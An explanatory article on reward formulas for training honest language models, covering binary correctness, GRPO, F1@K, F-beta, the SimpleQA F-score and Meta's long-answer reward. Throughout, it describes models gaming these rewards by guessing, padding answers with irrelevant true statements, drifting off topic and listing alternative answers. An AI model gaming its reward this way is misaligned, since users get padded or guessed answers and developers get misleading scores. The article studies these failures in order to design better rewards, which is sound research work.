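# Rewards for training honest language models: F1 scoring, calibration terms and how they fail

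## How a language model is rewarded for true statements

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. They sometimes write plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

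Language models can be trained with a reward for true statements. In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a score, and is adjusted so that high-scoring acts become more frequent. For a language model, the act is an answer. A grader, which can be a simple script or another language model, judges the whole answer or individual claims in it, and a formula converts these judgments into the reward. Some formulas also use the model's stated confidence. The choice of formula matters because training reinforces any behavior that the formula scores highly, whether or not its designers intended it.

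Developers apply such rewards after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining produces errors even if every sentence in the text is true. In their example, a model can't work out one person's birthday from another's, so if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A later reward mostly cannot teach the model the missing birthdays, but it can change what the model does when it doesn't know one.

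### Sampling, scoring and updating

A common algorithm for this kind of training is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. The model writes several answers to the same question, with some randomness so that they differ, and the grader scores each one. GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. The result is the answer's advantage:

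advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a question asks for the birth year of a little-known painter, who was born in 1874. The model writes four answers, and each earns a reward of 1 if it gives the right year and 0 otherwise.

| Sampled answer | Reward | Reward minus group mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1874" | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| "1871" | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
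| "1880" | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. GRPO now makes the tokens of "1874" more likely and the tokens of the other answers less likely, using the advantages as weights. "I don't know" gets the same negative weight as "1871". A clipping rule limits how much a single update can change the model, and a penalty term keeps the model close to a reference copy of itself. The process then repeats with new questions.

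The advantages depend only on differences between rewards within the group, so adding 5 to every reward would not change them. If all four answers earned 0, every advantage would be 0 and the model would learn nothing from the question.

Dividing by the standard deviation produces large advantages when nearly all of a group's answers are right, or nearly all are wrong, because the standard deviation is then small, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64. One right answer among 64 gets an advantage of about 7.9, whereas each right answer gets 1 if half the group is right, so a lucky correct answer to a hard question has a large effect on training. Some later versions of GRPO drop the division. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) uses one of these versions, which would give the advantages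 in the table's third column for the painter question. The textbook notes that without the division, questions the model almost always fails count for less, even though a rare success on one of them may be worth learning from.

### Why a right-or-wrong reward pays for guessing

The painter example uses the binary correctness reward, which is the standard choice for training models to reason and works well for raising accuracy. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) object that it gives a lucky guess the same score as a confident right answer, and an abstention the same score as a wrong answer. Abstention means declining to answer or to make a claim. A model can abstain by saying "I don't know", by asking for more context or, in a long answer, by leaving out a doubtful detail such as a date.

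If a guess has probability p of being right, its expected reward is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, while abstaining earns 0. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 on average, and even a birthday picked at random earns 1/365, or about 0.003. The break-even probability, above which answering raises the expected reward, is zero.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove this as a small theorem. They assume that the grader gives every response either 0 or 1, gives every abstention 0, and accepts at least one response to each question. The model does not know which responses the grader accepts, but the list of plausible responses is finite, so at least one of them must have a positive chance of acceptance. That response has a higher expected score than any abstention. The proof makes no assumption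 about how the model works or how much it knows. But if the grader accepts no response to a question, guessing and abstaining both score 0, so the reward favors neither.

Under GRPO, lucky guesses push the model toward guessing. If each guess has a 10% chance of being correct, a group of four guesses includes at least one correct answer about 34% of the time, and a group of 64 almost always does. Each correct guess makes that answer more likely in future and any "I don't know" in the same group less likely. If the question asks for a year, learning that year doesn't help the model with the next question, but the habit of naming a year plausibly carries over.

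Public tests of language models also reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks in 2025 and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers nearly every question and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors, yet Kalai and colleagues report that o4-mini has slightly higher plain accuracy. These results come from tests rather than training runs, but developers choose data and methods by their effect on such scores, so a training method that teaches a model to abstain can appear to make the model worse. Penalising wrong answers, or giving some credit for abstaining, would raise the break-even probability above zero.

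### Truthfulness, honesty and calibration

A reward for true statements does not penalize a lucky guess, because the guess is true. The problem seems to be that the model presents a guess as knowledge. Truthfulness, honesty and calibration are separate properties. Truthfulness is how well a model's claims match the world, honesty is how well they match what the model believes, and calibration is how well its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

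The painter in the earlier example was born in 1874. If everything the model has learned weakly supports 1871, the answer "1871, and I am 60% sure" is untruthful but still honest, provided that 60% matches the strength of the model's evidence. Answering "1874" only because the user's wording suggested that year would be truthful but dishonest.

A single answer can't show whether a model is calibrated, because calibration is a property of many answers together. Kalai and colleagues use the classic comparison with a weather forecaster: it should rain on about 60% of the days with a 60% forecast. A model can be calibrated in this sense without being honest. For example, a model might be certain and right on half of its questions, and have only a 20% chance of being right on each of the others, so that it is right 60% of the time overall. If it labels every answer "60% sure", it is perfectly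 calibrated, but none of those labels match its actual confidence in the answer.

Researchers replace the loose idea of a model's "belief" with something measurable. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) tried to reproduce five training methods. One of them, FAITH, has the model answer the same question several times and measures how far the answers agree. It uses this agreement to estimate whether the model has the knowledge and, separately, whether its answer reflects that knowledge. Most rewards for truth skip this step. Their grader checks a claim against outside evidence and has no access to the model's beliefs, so a reward based solely on these verdicts measures only truthfulness.

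Damani and colleagues' results suggest how this neglect affects calibration. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with the binary correctness reward on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. At test time they asked the model to state its confidence in each answer.

Training with a binary reward raised accuracy on HotpotQA from 39.7% to 63.0%. The calibration error, an average gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers, fell from 0.53 to 0.37, which matches the 37% of answers that were still wrong. The confidences were no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. These figures fit a model that claims near-total certainty every time and has only become right more often. On six other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed, the calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46. The binary reward did not score the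 confidences, so training did not push the model to improve them. The experiment covers only one small model, though, and larger ones may be better calibrated to begin with.

### Grading a long answer claim by claim

A script can check a single fact, such as a birth year, against a stored answer, but a biography contains dozens of facts. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that biographies from three commercial systems averaged between 26 and 41 facts, depending on the system. In ChatGPT's biographies, 40% of the sentences mixed facts that Wikipedia supports with facts that it does not, so a single verdict on a whole biography gives little information about its accuracy.

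FActScore and its successors grade in three steps: claim extraction, evidence search and verdict. Extraction splits a sentence such as "Marie Curie, a remarkable woman from Warsaw, won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1912" into short claims with one piece of information each: Curie was remarkable, she came from Warsaw, and she won the chemistry prize in 1912. The search step then looks up passages relevant to each claim, and a person or a language model decides whether they support it. The claim about Warsaw passes, but the claim about the prize fails because the sources give the year as 1911.

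The claim that Curie was remarkable is harder to grade, and the best-known graders handle such claims differently. FActScore breaks a text into all its facts and checks the relevant ones against Wikipedia, which suits biographies. According to *HalluLens* (2025), SAFE uses Google Search instead, so it covers more topics and more recent events. Amatya and colleagues report that SAFE also rewrites vague references, changing "she" to "Marie Curie", for example, and removes claims it classifies as irrelevant to the question.

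Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, object that both methods assume every claim can be proven true or false. Their own grader, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims, so it leaves out judgments like "remarkable". *VeriFastScore* (2025), a later attempt to speed it up, defines a verifiable claim as one that describes a single event or state, with whatever details of time and place are needed to identify what the claim is about.

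All of these graders check whether evidence supports a claim, which is a weaker standard than whether the claim is true. Min and colleagues chose the word "supported" deliberately, because sources conflict and a reader has to trust some source. This matters when the verdict becomes a reward, because a true claim gets the same label as a false one if the search finds no evidence for it, as Amatya and colleagues note. Verdicts can also be wrong for other reasons. FActScore also gives every claim equal weight, so the painter's birthplace counts as much as the name of his dog.

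Chen and colleagues report that earlier projects used such graders to prepare training data. These projects graded answers in advance, paired better-graded answers with worse ones, and trained the model to prefer the better ones. GRPO needs a new grade for every answer the model writes during training, which made cost and speed obstacles. Min and colleagues paid freelancers about $4 to check each biography. *DeepSeekMath* trained on roughly 144,000 questions with 64 answers to each, and grading that many answers once at $4 each would cost about $37 million. Automatic grading removes most of the expense, but the original VeriScore takes around two minutes per answer. Chen and colleagues ran its steps in parallel, with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, both extracting and judging the claims. This cut the time to under five seconds, which is fast enough to score answers during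 training.

A model trained on this reward can also learn reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing what it was meant to encourage. Chen and colleagues describe an extreme hypothetical case in which a model recites the same Wikipedia article whatever the question. Nearly all its claims would be judged true even though it never answered the user.

Now suppose the question asks for the painter's whole life. The answer makes 20 claims, evidence supports 12 of them, and a full answer would contain 20 supported claims. These numbers are close to real ones. When Amatya and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, write biographies, VeriScore counted an average of 27.6 claims per text, of which 12.0 were supported. The target was 20. This target is a convention, since nobody has a complete list of the facts worth stating about each person. According to *Only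 Say What You Know* (2026), VeriScore sets it at the median number of supported claims in different models' answers on the same kind of task.

F1 combines the share of an answer's claims that have support with the share of the wanted claims that the answer supplies. The painter's biography scores 0.6. A binary reward for flawless answers gives it 0, the same as a biography with 19 supported claims and one unsupported claim. If each of the 20 claims had an independent 60% chance of support, the model would produce a flawless answer about once in 27,000 tries, and only about one in 430 groups of 64 answers would contain one. In all the other groups, every reward and every advantage is 0, so the model doesn't learn to prefer 12 supported claims to 2.

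## F1 and partial credit for a list of claims

Partial credit is a reward between the minimum and the maximum for an answer that is only partly right. F1 is a common way to give partial credit for long answers. If only 2 of the 20 claims in the painter's biography were supported, it would get 0.1 instead of 0.6. Under F1, the answers in a GRPO group will nearly always have different rewards, so the model can learn from almost every question.

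Let T be the number of claims in the answer, S the number that evidence supports, and K the number of supported claims expected of a full answer. Then:

precision P = S / T

recall R = min(1, S / K)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S = 0

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it lies close to the smaller of the two. A biography consisting of one supported claim has a precision of 1 and, with K = 20, a recall of 0.05. Their ordinary average is 0.53, but F1 is 0.095.

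### Precision or recall alone

Suppose the reward is precision alone, and an answer has S supported claims out of T. Adding a claim with probability p of being supported changes the expected precision from S/T to (S + p)/(T + 1), which is higher only if p is greater than S/T. Any claim less certain than the answer's average therefore lowers the expected score, and cutting it raises the score. Each cut also raises the average, so the next-weakest claim falls below it and is cut too, until only the claim the model is most confident in remains. Huang and Chen (2024) raise this objection in *FactAlign*.

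Recall alone has the opposite effect. It doesn't penalize unsupported claims, so adding any claim that might be supported raises the expected score until the answer has K supported claims. A list of a hundred guesses can therefore score higher than a careful paragraph.

In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, with a reward close to the precision-only case. The reward averaged an estimated truth score over all the claims in an answer and added small terms for format, length and readability. On LongWiki, a set of questions that call for long answers based on Wikipedia, precision rose from 0.435 to 0.724 and recall fell from 0.661 to 0.369. In another run, which started from a fine-tuned version of the model, the main reward was FActScore's precision. Precision rose from 0.532 to 0.647 and recall fell from 0.503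 to 0.472. When they added the number of claims to that reward, recall reached 0.616 and precision 0.568, both above their starting values. F1 with K = 32 was 0.494 before training, 0.510 with the precision reward and 0.610 with both terms.

### When one more claim raises F1

As long as S is below K, substituting S/T and S/K into the formula gives a simpler one:

F1 = 2S / (T + K)

One more claim raises T by 1 and S by p on average, so the expected score becomes 2(S + p)/(T + K + 1). This exceeds the old score exactly when

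p > S / (T + K) = F1 / 2

The break-even probability is half the current F1. For the painter's biography it is 12/40, or 0.30. A supported claim would raise the score from 0.600 to 0.634, and an unsupported one would lower it to 0.585. Because the possible gain is more than twice the possible loss, adding a claim with a 35% chance of being supported raises the expected score, to 0.602. Adding ten such claims raises it to 0.62, while the expected share of supported claims falls from 60% to about 52% and the expected number of unsupported claims rises from 8 to 14.5.

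The threshold depends on how good the answer already is. If F1 is 0.9, a further claim needs a 45% chance of support, but if F1 is 0.2, a 10% chance is enough. A model that knows less about a subject can therefore raise its reward with less likely guesses. When S is 0, the threshold is also 0, so a model that knows nothing about the painter scores 0 for "I don't know" and slightly more than 0, on average, for any claim that might be true. The binary correctness reward creates an incentive to guess, and F1 removes it only for doubtful additions to an answer that already contains something right.

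Research on classifiers, programs that decide which labels apply to an item, reached the same rule long before F1 was used to train chatbots. In *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) prove that a classifier with calibrated probabilities gets the best F1 by assigning every label whose probability is at least half of that best F1. Their formula is the one above, where S is now the number of correctly assigned labels, T the number of assigned labels, and K the number of labels that truly apply. For a biography, the model would start with the claim it is most confident in and add claims in order of confidence until the next claim's chance of being supported is below half the current F1.

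Whether a label is worth assigning therefore depends on the other labels in its batch. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, a label with a probability of 0.1 is worth assigning if it is the most likely in its batch. If the batch also contains many labels with a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is near 2/3 and the label would need a probability above 1/3. They also prove that a classifier that has no information about which items a label fits should assign it to all of them. This happened when they tagged biomedical articles from a vocabulary of 26,853 terms and chose thresholds that maximized the average F1 per term. The program assigned several very rare terms, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test articles.

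A language model that can't tell its good claims from its bad ones can also raise its expected F1 by making more claims. If each claim has a 10% chance of being supported and K is 20, a biography with 20 claims has an expected F1 of 0.1, and one with 200 claims has an expected F1 of about 0.18.

### The cap, F-beta and the choice of K

Once an answer has K supported claims, recall stays at 1 and F1 becomes 2S/(S + T), which depends only on precision. The break-even probability then jumps to slightly above the current precision. For example, suppose a model's claims are right about 60% of the time, again with K = 20. When 19 of its 32 claims have support, the next claim needs a 37% chance of being supported to break even. When 20 of 33 do, the next one needs a 61% chance. In practice the change would be more gradual, because the verdicts come only after the answer is written. K still acts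 as a target length, because doubtful claims raise the expected reward up to that point and mostly lower it beyond.

A designer who wants a stricter threshold can use F-beta, a version of F1 with adjustable weights:

F-beta = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

Values of β below 1 give precision more weight. Below the cap, the formula reduces to (1 + β²)S/(T + β²K), and the same steps as before give a break-even probability of F-beta/(1 + β²). With β = 0.5, the painter's biography still scores 0.6 because its precision and recall are equal, but a further claim now needs a 48% chance of support to break even, instead of 30%. The highest possible threshold below the cap rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The threshold is still lower for worse answers, and zero for an answer with no supported claims.

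| Reward for the painter's biography (12 of 20 claims supported) | Break-even probability of the next claim |
|---|---|
| Precision only | 0.60 |
| F1 with K = 10 (above the cap) | 0.61 |
| F-beta with β = 0.5, K = 20 | 0.48 |
| F1 with K = 20 | 0.30 |
| F-beta with β = 2, K = 20 | 0.12 |
| F1 with K = 100 | 0.10 |
| Recall only, K = 20 | 0 |

K matters as much as β, and nobody has a principled way to choose it. Even descriptions of VeriScore's median differ. Song and colleagues count all extracted claims, whereas *Only Say What You Know* counts only the supported ones, which would give a lower K. Chen and colleagues call K a "semi-arbitrary constant" and report the number of supported claims instead. Amatya and colleagues scored the same biographies from one untrained model with several values of K derived from different pools of models. F1 was 0.442 with K = 5 and 0.331 with K = 29.

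These objections concern evaluation, but in training K also determines how much guessing the reward encourages. Using the same K for every subject is especially a problem for obscure ones. If sources contain only six facts about a minor painter, a biography with exactly those six has an F1 of 0.46 at K = 20, and adding any claim to which the model assigns more than a 23% chance of being true still raises the expected score.

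### The short-answer F-score

Tests with one short answer per question have an F-score of their own. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced SimpleQA in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* and sorted responses into correct, incorrect and not attempted. Their F-score is the harmonic mean of two shares: correct answers among all questions, and correct answers among attempted questions. If c answers are correct, i are incorrect and n questions are not attempted, it works out as

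F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n)

The score gives some credit for declining to answer. A model that attempts every question and gets 30% right scores 0.30, and so does a model that attempts fewer than a quarter of the questions but gets 80% of those right.

The formula has the same form as F1@K, with attempted questions in place of T and all questions in place of K. Attempting one more question adds 1 to the denominator and, on average, 2p to the numerator, so the break-even probability is F/2.

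Wei and colleagues give a different figure, warning that the score encourages a model to guess whenever it is at least 50% sure, a point they credit to Adam Kalai. Their proof shows that guessing always scores higher than abstaining when the probability of being right is exactly one half. That is correct, but it understates the problem. F cannot exceed 1, so the true threshold never exceeds 50%, and for the models they tested it was far lower.

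| Model (2024) | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | F-score | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% | 8.2% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6% | 90.5% | 0.9% | 8.6% | 4.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 35.0% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 38.4% | 19.2% |
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | 44.8% | 22.4% |

GPT-4o mini gave more than four times as many wrong answers as Claude 3 Haiku but had a slightly higher F-score. If Haiku had guessed at every question it declined, with a 5% chance of being right each time, its F-score would have risen from 8.2% to about 8.9%, and its share of wrong answers would have risen from 20% to 91%.

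The break-even probability rises as models improve. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) kept the F-score as the headline measure for a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best result at publication, 55.6%, which puts the break-even probability at 27.8%. A fixed penalty for wrong answers, the alternative Wei and colleagues recommend, would keep the break-even probability the same for every model.

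### Averages, pools and empty answers

The SimpleQA F-score pools the results from all the questions in a test before calculating any ratios. The formula reduces to the binary correctness reward when applied to a single question. A developer who used it to reward answers one at a time would therefore lose the small incentive to abstain that it gives over a whole test.

Pooling also matters for long answers. Suppose a model writes a biography of a famous painter, with 18 of 20 claims supported, and one of an obscure painter, with 2 of 10 supported. If K is 20 for both, the F1 scores are 0.90 and 0.13. If the final score is their average, adding a claim raises the expected score when its chance of support is above 45% for the famous painter, but only 7% for the obscure one. If the grader instead adds up the counts first (20 supported claims out of 30, with a target of 40), F1 is 0.57 and the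 threshold is 29% for both biographies. Song and colleagues average over answers, and reinforcement learning normally does too, because each answer needs its own reward. Averaging therefore encourages the most guessing on the subjects the model knows least about.

An answer with no claims needs a special rule because its precision is 0 divided by 0. Its F1 is 0 under the usual convention, the same as for an answer with thirty false claims. If evaluators set the precision of an empty answer to 1, no other answer can score higher. If they set it to 0, an empty answer never scores higher than a guess. If they leave empty answers out of the average, a model can look precise by rarely making claims. Amatya and colleagues tested one model that mostly gave one-word answers, and its precision on a set of general instructions was 0.101 with empty answers counted as 0 and 0.781 with them left out.

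### Required claims and contradictions

F1@K counts claims without asking which ones a good answer ought to contain. Some graders start from a list of required claims instead. Dorm and Vesterbacka (2026), in *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science*, use such a list to test their company's literature search service. A judge model marks each required claim as stated, contradicted or not addressed. If C is the share of claims stated and D the share contradicted, then

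score = 2C(1 − D) / (C + 1 − D)

In one of their examples, an answer about stroke risk states two of three required claims and doesn't address the third, which gives 0.80.

Unlike F1@K, this formula gives an error a lower score than an omission. An answer that states half the required claims and contradicts the other half scores 0.5. If it omitted the other half instead, D would be 0 and the score would be 0.67. But the penalty for contradiction is mild. If the model guesses at the half it doesn't know, each guess has a chance p of being right, and every wrong guess contradicts the list, its expected score is 0.5 + 0.5p. This is better than silence when p exceeds one third. On a long list, the first few guesses raise the expected score when p exceeds only about 20%.

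False claims about matters outside the list do not lower the score. Li and colleagues trained with a related reward, and their results suggest that this can reduce precision. For each question, they had the base model write eight answers and compiled a checklist of the claims that Wikipedia supported. The reward combined the share of the checklist that an answer stated with its accuracy on the checklist items it addressed. Training with this as the only factual reward raised recall on LongFact, a set of prompts for long factual answers, from 0.614 to 0.729, but lowered precision over all claims from 0.685 to 0.672. Giving half the weight to the truth score for every claim corrected this. On LongWiki, that mixture raised precision from 0.435 to 0.552 and left recall slightly higher than before training, at 0.681.

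### Training on F1@100

FactAlign used F1 as a training signal. Huang and Chen sampled answers, graded the claims in them against Wikipedia and labelled an answer desirable if its F1 with K = 100 exceeded 0.75. They then trained the model on these labels with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from single answers labelled good or bad, and repeated the cycle three times with new answers. They also labelled individual sentences, marking a sentence desirable only if every claim in it was supported.

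The cut-off can label a fully supported answer undesirable and one with many unsupported claims desirable. An answer with 60 claims, all supported, has an F1 of exactly 0.75 and falls on the undesirable side, while an answer with 100 claims, 24 of them unsupported, passes with 0.76. Huang and Chen also tried cut-offs of 0.65 and 0.85, which worked less well, and note that 0.75 divided the answers about evenly.

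| Model | Claims per answer | Precision | F1@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 66.8 → 135.1 | 77.4% → 79.6% | 61.7% → 86.5% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 81.5 → 106.7 | 74.4% → 78.3% | 66.9% → 82.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 121.5 → 132.6 | 71.9% → 78.5% | 80.0% → 87.3% |

Gemma's gain comes almost entirely from longer answers. If it had made the same number of claims as before training, with its new precision, its F1 would have been about 64%. Unsupported claims per answer rose from roughly 15 to 28. Huang and Chen acknowledge that training mainly increased the amount of output. The test prompts asked for as much detail as possible, so a longer answer was not necessarily worse.

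The three models differ as one would expect if the break-even probability jumps at K. Before training, Gemma averaged about 52 supported claims per answer and Llama about 87, close to the cap of 100 at which recall stops rising. Gemma doubled its number of claims and gained 2 points of precision, whereas Llama added 9% more claims and gained nearly 7 points. Phi-3 Mini falls in between on all of these measures. Three models are too few to establish the pattern, and they also differ in size and earlier training.

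The general-purpose preference data also affected the results. After one training cycle without the sentence labels, Gemma's F1 was 73.1%, but its precision had dropped to 73.3%, below its starting value. A run on the general data alone ended lower still, with an F1 of 68.9% and a precision of 69.9%, so the drop should not be blamed on the F1 label. Without the general data, the model often repeated itself and its F1 did not improve.

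The recall formula printed in *FactAlign* divides the number of all claims, supported or not, by K, which would directly reward false claims. This looks like a misprint, because the reported starting F1 for Gemma is 61.7%, and Gemma's starting averages would give about 62% under the standard formula but about 72% under the printed one. Amatya and colleagues checked the method independently and got mixed results. They found that a released FactAlign model gained 2.7 points, but a model they retrained themselves without the general data lost 2.6 points.

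### Search agents trained on word overlap

F1 is also a common reward for search agents, which are language models that query a search engine, read the results and give a short answer. In this setting, F1 is computed over words rather than claims. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) describes the usual procedure. A script converts the answer and the reference to lowercase, removes punctuation and compares the two sets of words. Precision is the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer. The alternative is exact match, which gives 1 if the two texts are identical after this clean-up and 0 otherwise.

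F1 seems fairer than exact match to a correct but incomplete answer, but it also gives credit to wrong answers that share words with the reference. If the reference is "Vincent van Gogh", the answer "van Gogh" gets an F1 of 0.8 and an exact match of 0, while "Theo van Gogh", the painter's brother, gets an F1 of 0.67. The gap between the two measures can be sizable. *AutoSearch* (2026) reports that Search-R1, an earlier search agent, averages 32.9% on exact match and 40.4% on F1 over six sets of questions.

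Word overlap can also reward a list of alternatives. Suppose an agent thinks 1871 and 1874 are equally likely. Naming one year earns 0.5 on average, but "1871, 1874" always earns 0.67, because recall is 1 and precision is 0.5. With k equally likely one-word candidates, naming all of them earns 2/(k + 1) and naming one earns 1/k on average, so the full list scores higher whenever k > 1. The SimpleQA grader, by contrast, marks a response as incorrect if it names a wrong person next to the right one.

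Developers have adjusted the basic reward in several ways. *DeepResearcher* (2025) gives an answer −1 if its format is wrong and its F1 score otherwise. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) gives the F1 score only if the format is right, and *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) combines F1 with a separate format reward. AutoSearch also has the model give a provisional answer after each search and rewards any improvement over the best earlier one. If the best answer so far scored 0.4 and the next one scores 0.8, that search earns 0.4. A search that leaves the score unchanged earns 0.

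*Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains on 90,447 HotpotQA questions and sets any F1 below 0.3 to zero. It measures success by exact match. The cut-off removes credit for a stray shared word and for lists of more than five one-word candidates, but answering "Theo van Gogh" when the correct answer is "Vincent van Gogh" would still earn 0.67.

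Training on this reward can also collapse. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) examined unstable runs with an F1 reward and found that the score fell sharply when the agent stopped giving answers, while accuracy on the questions it did answer stayed fairly stable. The paper attributes this to the agent avoiding decisive steps to reduce risk. The formula gives no incentive to do so, since silence scores 0 and an answer never scores less. But a wrong answer with no overlap also scores 0, so the reward doesn't favor a failed attempt over no attempt. Training that keeps making wrong answers less likely could plausibly drift toward silence.

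The proposed remedy, F1+, subtracts 0.1 if the agent never searches and another 0.1 if it gives no answer. A wrong answer, which used to score the same as no answer, now scores higher, so an agent whose search has turned up nothing earns more by guessing, even wrongly, than by leaving the question unanswered.

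## How models game rewards that count claims

Precision, recall and F1 all depend on how many claims an answer makes and how many of them have support. A model can improve these counts without writing a better answer. It can drop everything it isn't sure of, which leaves a short, uninformative answer. It can also pad the answer with true statements that don't help answer the question, or drift to a topic it knows more about.

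### Meta's reward for long answers

Chen and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, designed a reward to prevent all of these. For an answer with T claims, of which F are supported, it is

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μW

W is 1 if a language model rates the answer above a reference answer and 0 otherwise. The weights are λ and μ. An answer in the wrong format gets −1. The model being trained reasons at length before it answers, but the grader checks only the final answer.

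The first term is precision with 1 added to the denominator. The 1 prevents division by zero when an answer has no claims, and it weakens the incentive to shorten answers. When every claim is supported, an answer with one claim scores 0.5, an answer with ten scores 0.91, and an answer with fifty scores 0.98.

The detail term, λ log(1 + F), rewards each additional supported claim less than the one before. With λ = 0.1, the first ten supported claims add 0.24 to the reward, and going from 40 to 50 adds only 0.02. Unlike recall, this term needs no target number K.

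The relevance term, μW, is meant to prevent topic drift. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked a model "Who is Leon Wildes?" It replied that he was an immigration attorney, that details of his work were not readily available, and that it could offer information on immigration law instead. It then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was detailed and had high precision, so the first two terms gave it a high score. The untrained model determines W by writing its own answer to the question and judging whether that answer or the trained model's is better.

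### The break-even probability

Under the precision term alone, another claim raises the expected reward if its chance of support exceeds F/(T + 1), the current value of the term. For the painter's biography, with 12 of 20 claims supported, that is 12/21, or 0.57. The detail term lowers this threshold, because a supported claim raises log(1 + F) and an unsupported one leaves it unchanged. Here the threshold becomes

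p = (12/21) / (1 + λ × 22 × log(14/13))

This gives a threshold of 0.56 with λ = 0.01 and 0.49 with λ = 0.1. Even with the larger weight, the reward is much stricter about doubtful claims than F1 with K = 20, which has a threshold of 0.30 for the same biography.

A strict threshold doesn't discourage filler, though, because a general truth such as "painters use pigments" is almost certain to pass, while the year of the painter's first exhibition might have a 60% chance. The relevance term has to discourage filler instead. With μ = 0.1, winning the comparison adds about as much to the score as two more supported claims in a 20-claim answer. The painter's biography scores 0.57 + 0.10 = 0.67 if it wins, but adding seven true remarks about art in general raises its score to 19/28, or 0.68, even though they make it lose the comparison.

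### What happened when terms were left out

Chen and colleagues sampled ten answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of about 3,000 questions and fine-tuned the model on the most precise answer to each. They then trained it with GRPO on about 4,000 more questions, sampling four answers to each. The table shows averages over six test sets. For the win rate, GPT-4o compared each model's answers with the untrained model's.

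| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

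Chen and colleagues warn that training on precision tends to shorten answers, yet training on the precision term alone raised the number of supported claims from 23.5 to 30.0. The added 1 in the denominator favors longer answers, but at constant precision, going from 20 claims to 40 raises the term by only about 2%. More likely, the model learned to make safe, general statements, which raise both precision and the number of supported claims. The lower win rate is consistent with this, and Chen and colleagues also suspect that some of the added facts were less relevant.

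Adding the detail term raised precision further, which is surprising because the term lowers the break-even probability. Chen and colleagues examined the answers and found more general statements that were correct but less relevant. This model had the highest precision in the table, but GPT-4o preferred its answers to the untrained model's only 37% of the time.

The relevance term raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4% and lowered precision by 1.6 points. With all three terms and λ = 0.1, the model made 88% more supported claims than before training, but the win rate fell to 45.7%. Chen and colleagues call this a return of reward hacking, though a milder form than with precision alone. The two win rates, 45.7% and 43.5%, differ by only about two points.

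Their main model was trained without a detail term in the reward (λ = 0, μ = 0.1). Its precision is 23.1 points higher than the untrained model's, and its answers contain 23% more supported claims. On biographies, precision rose from 25.9% to 47.1%.

Training on fixed pairs of better and worse answers achieved nearly the same average precision, 67.8%, but a win rate of only 37.8%. Chen and colleagues used only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 10%. The more factual answer is often shorter because it leaves out false statements, so without this rule the model would have learned to be brief. The rule kept answers from getting shorter, but their quality still fell. The pairs were chosen for precision, with no check on relevance.

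One of their examples shows the improvement and some of the padding that remains. Asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the untrained model invented a deadly riot and listed the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine as one of the hospital's psychiatrists. The trained model left out such details, but it gave the address twice and remarked that the hospital's range of specialties made it a comprehensive medical center.

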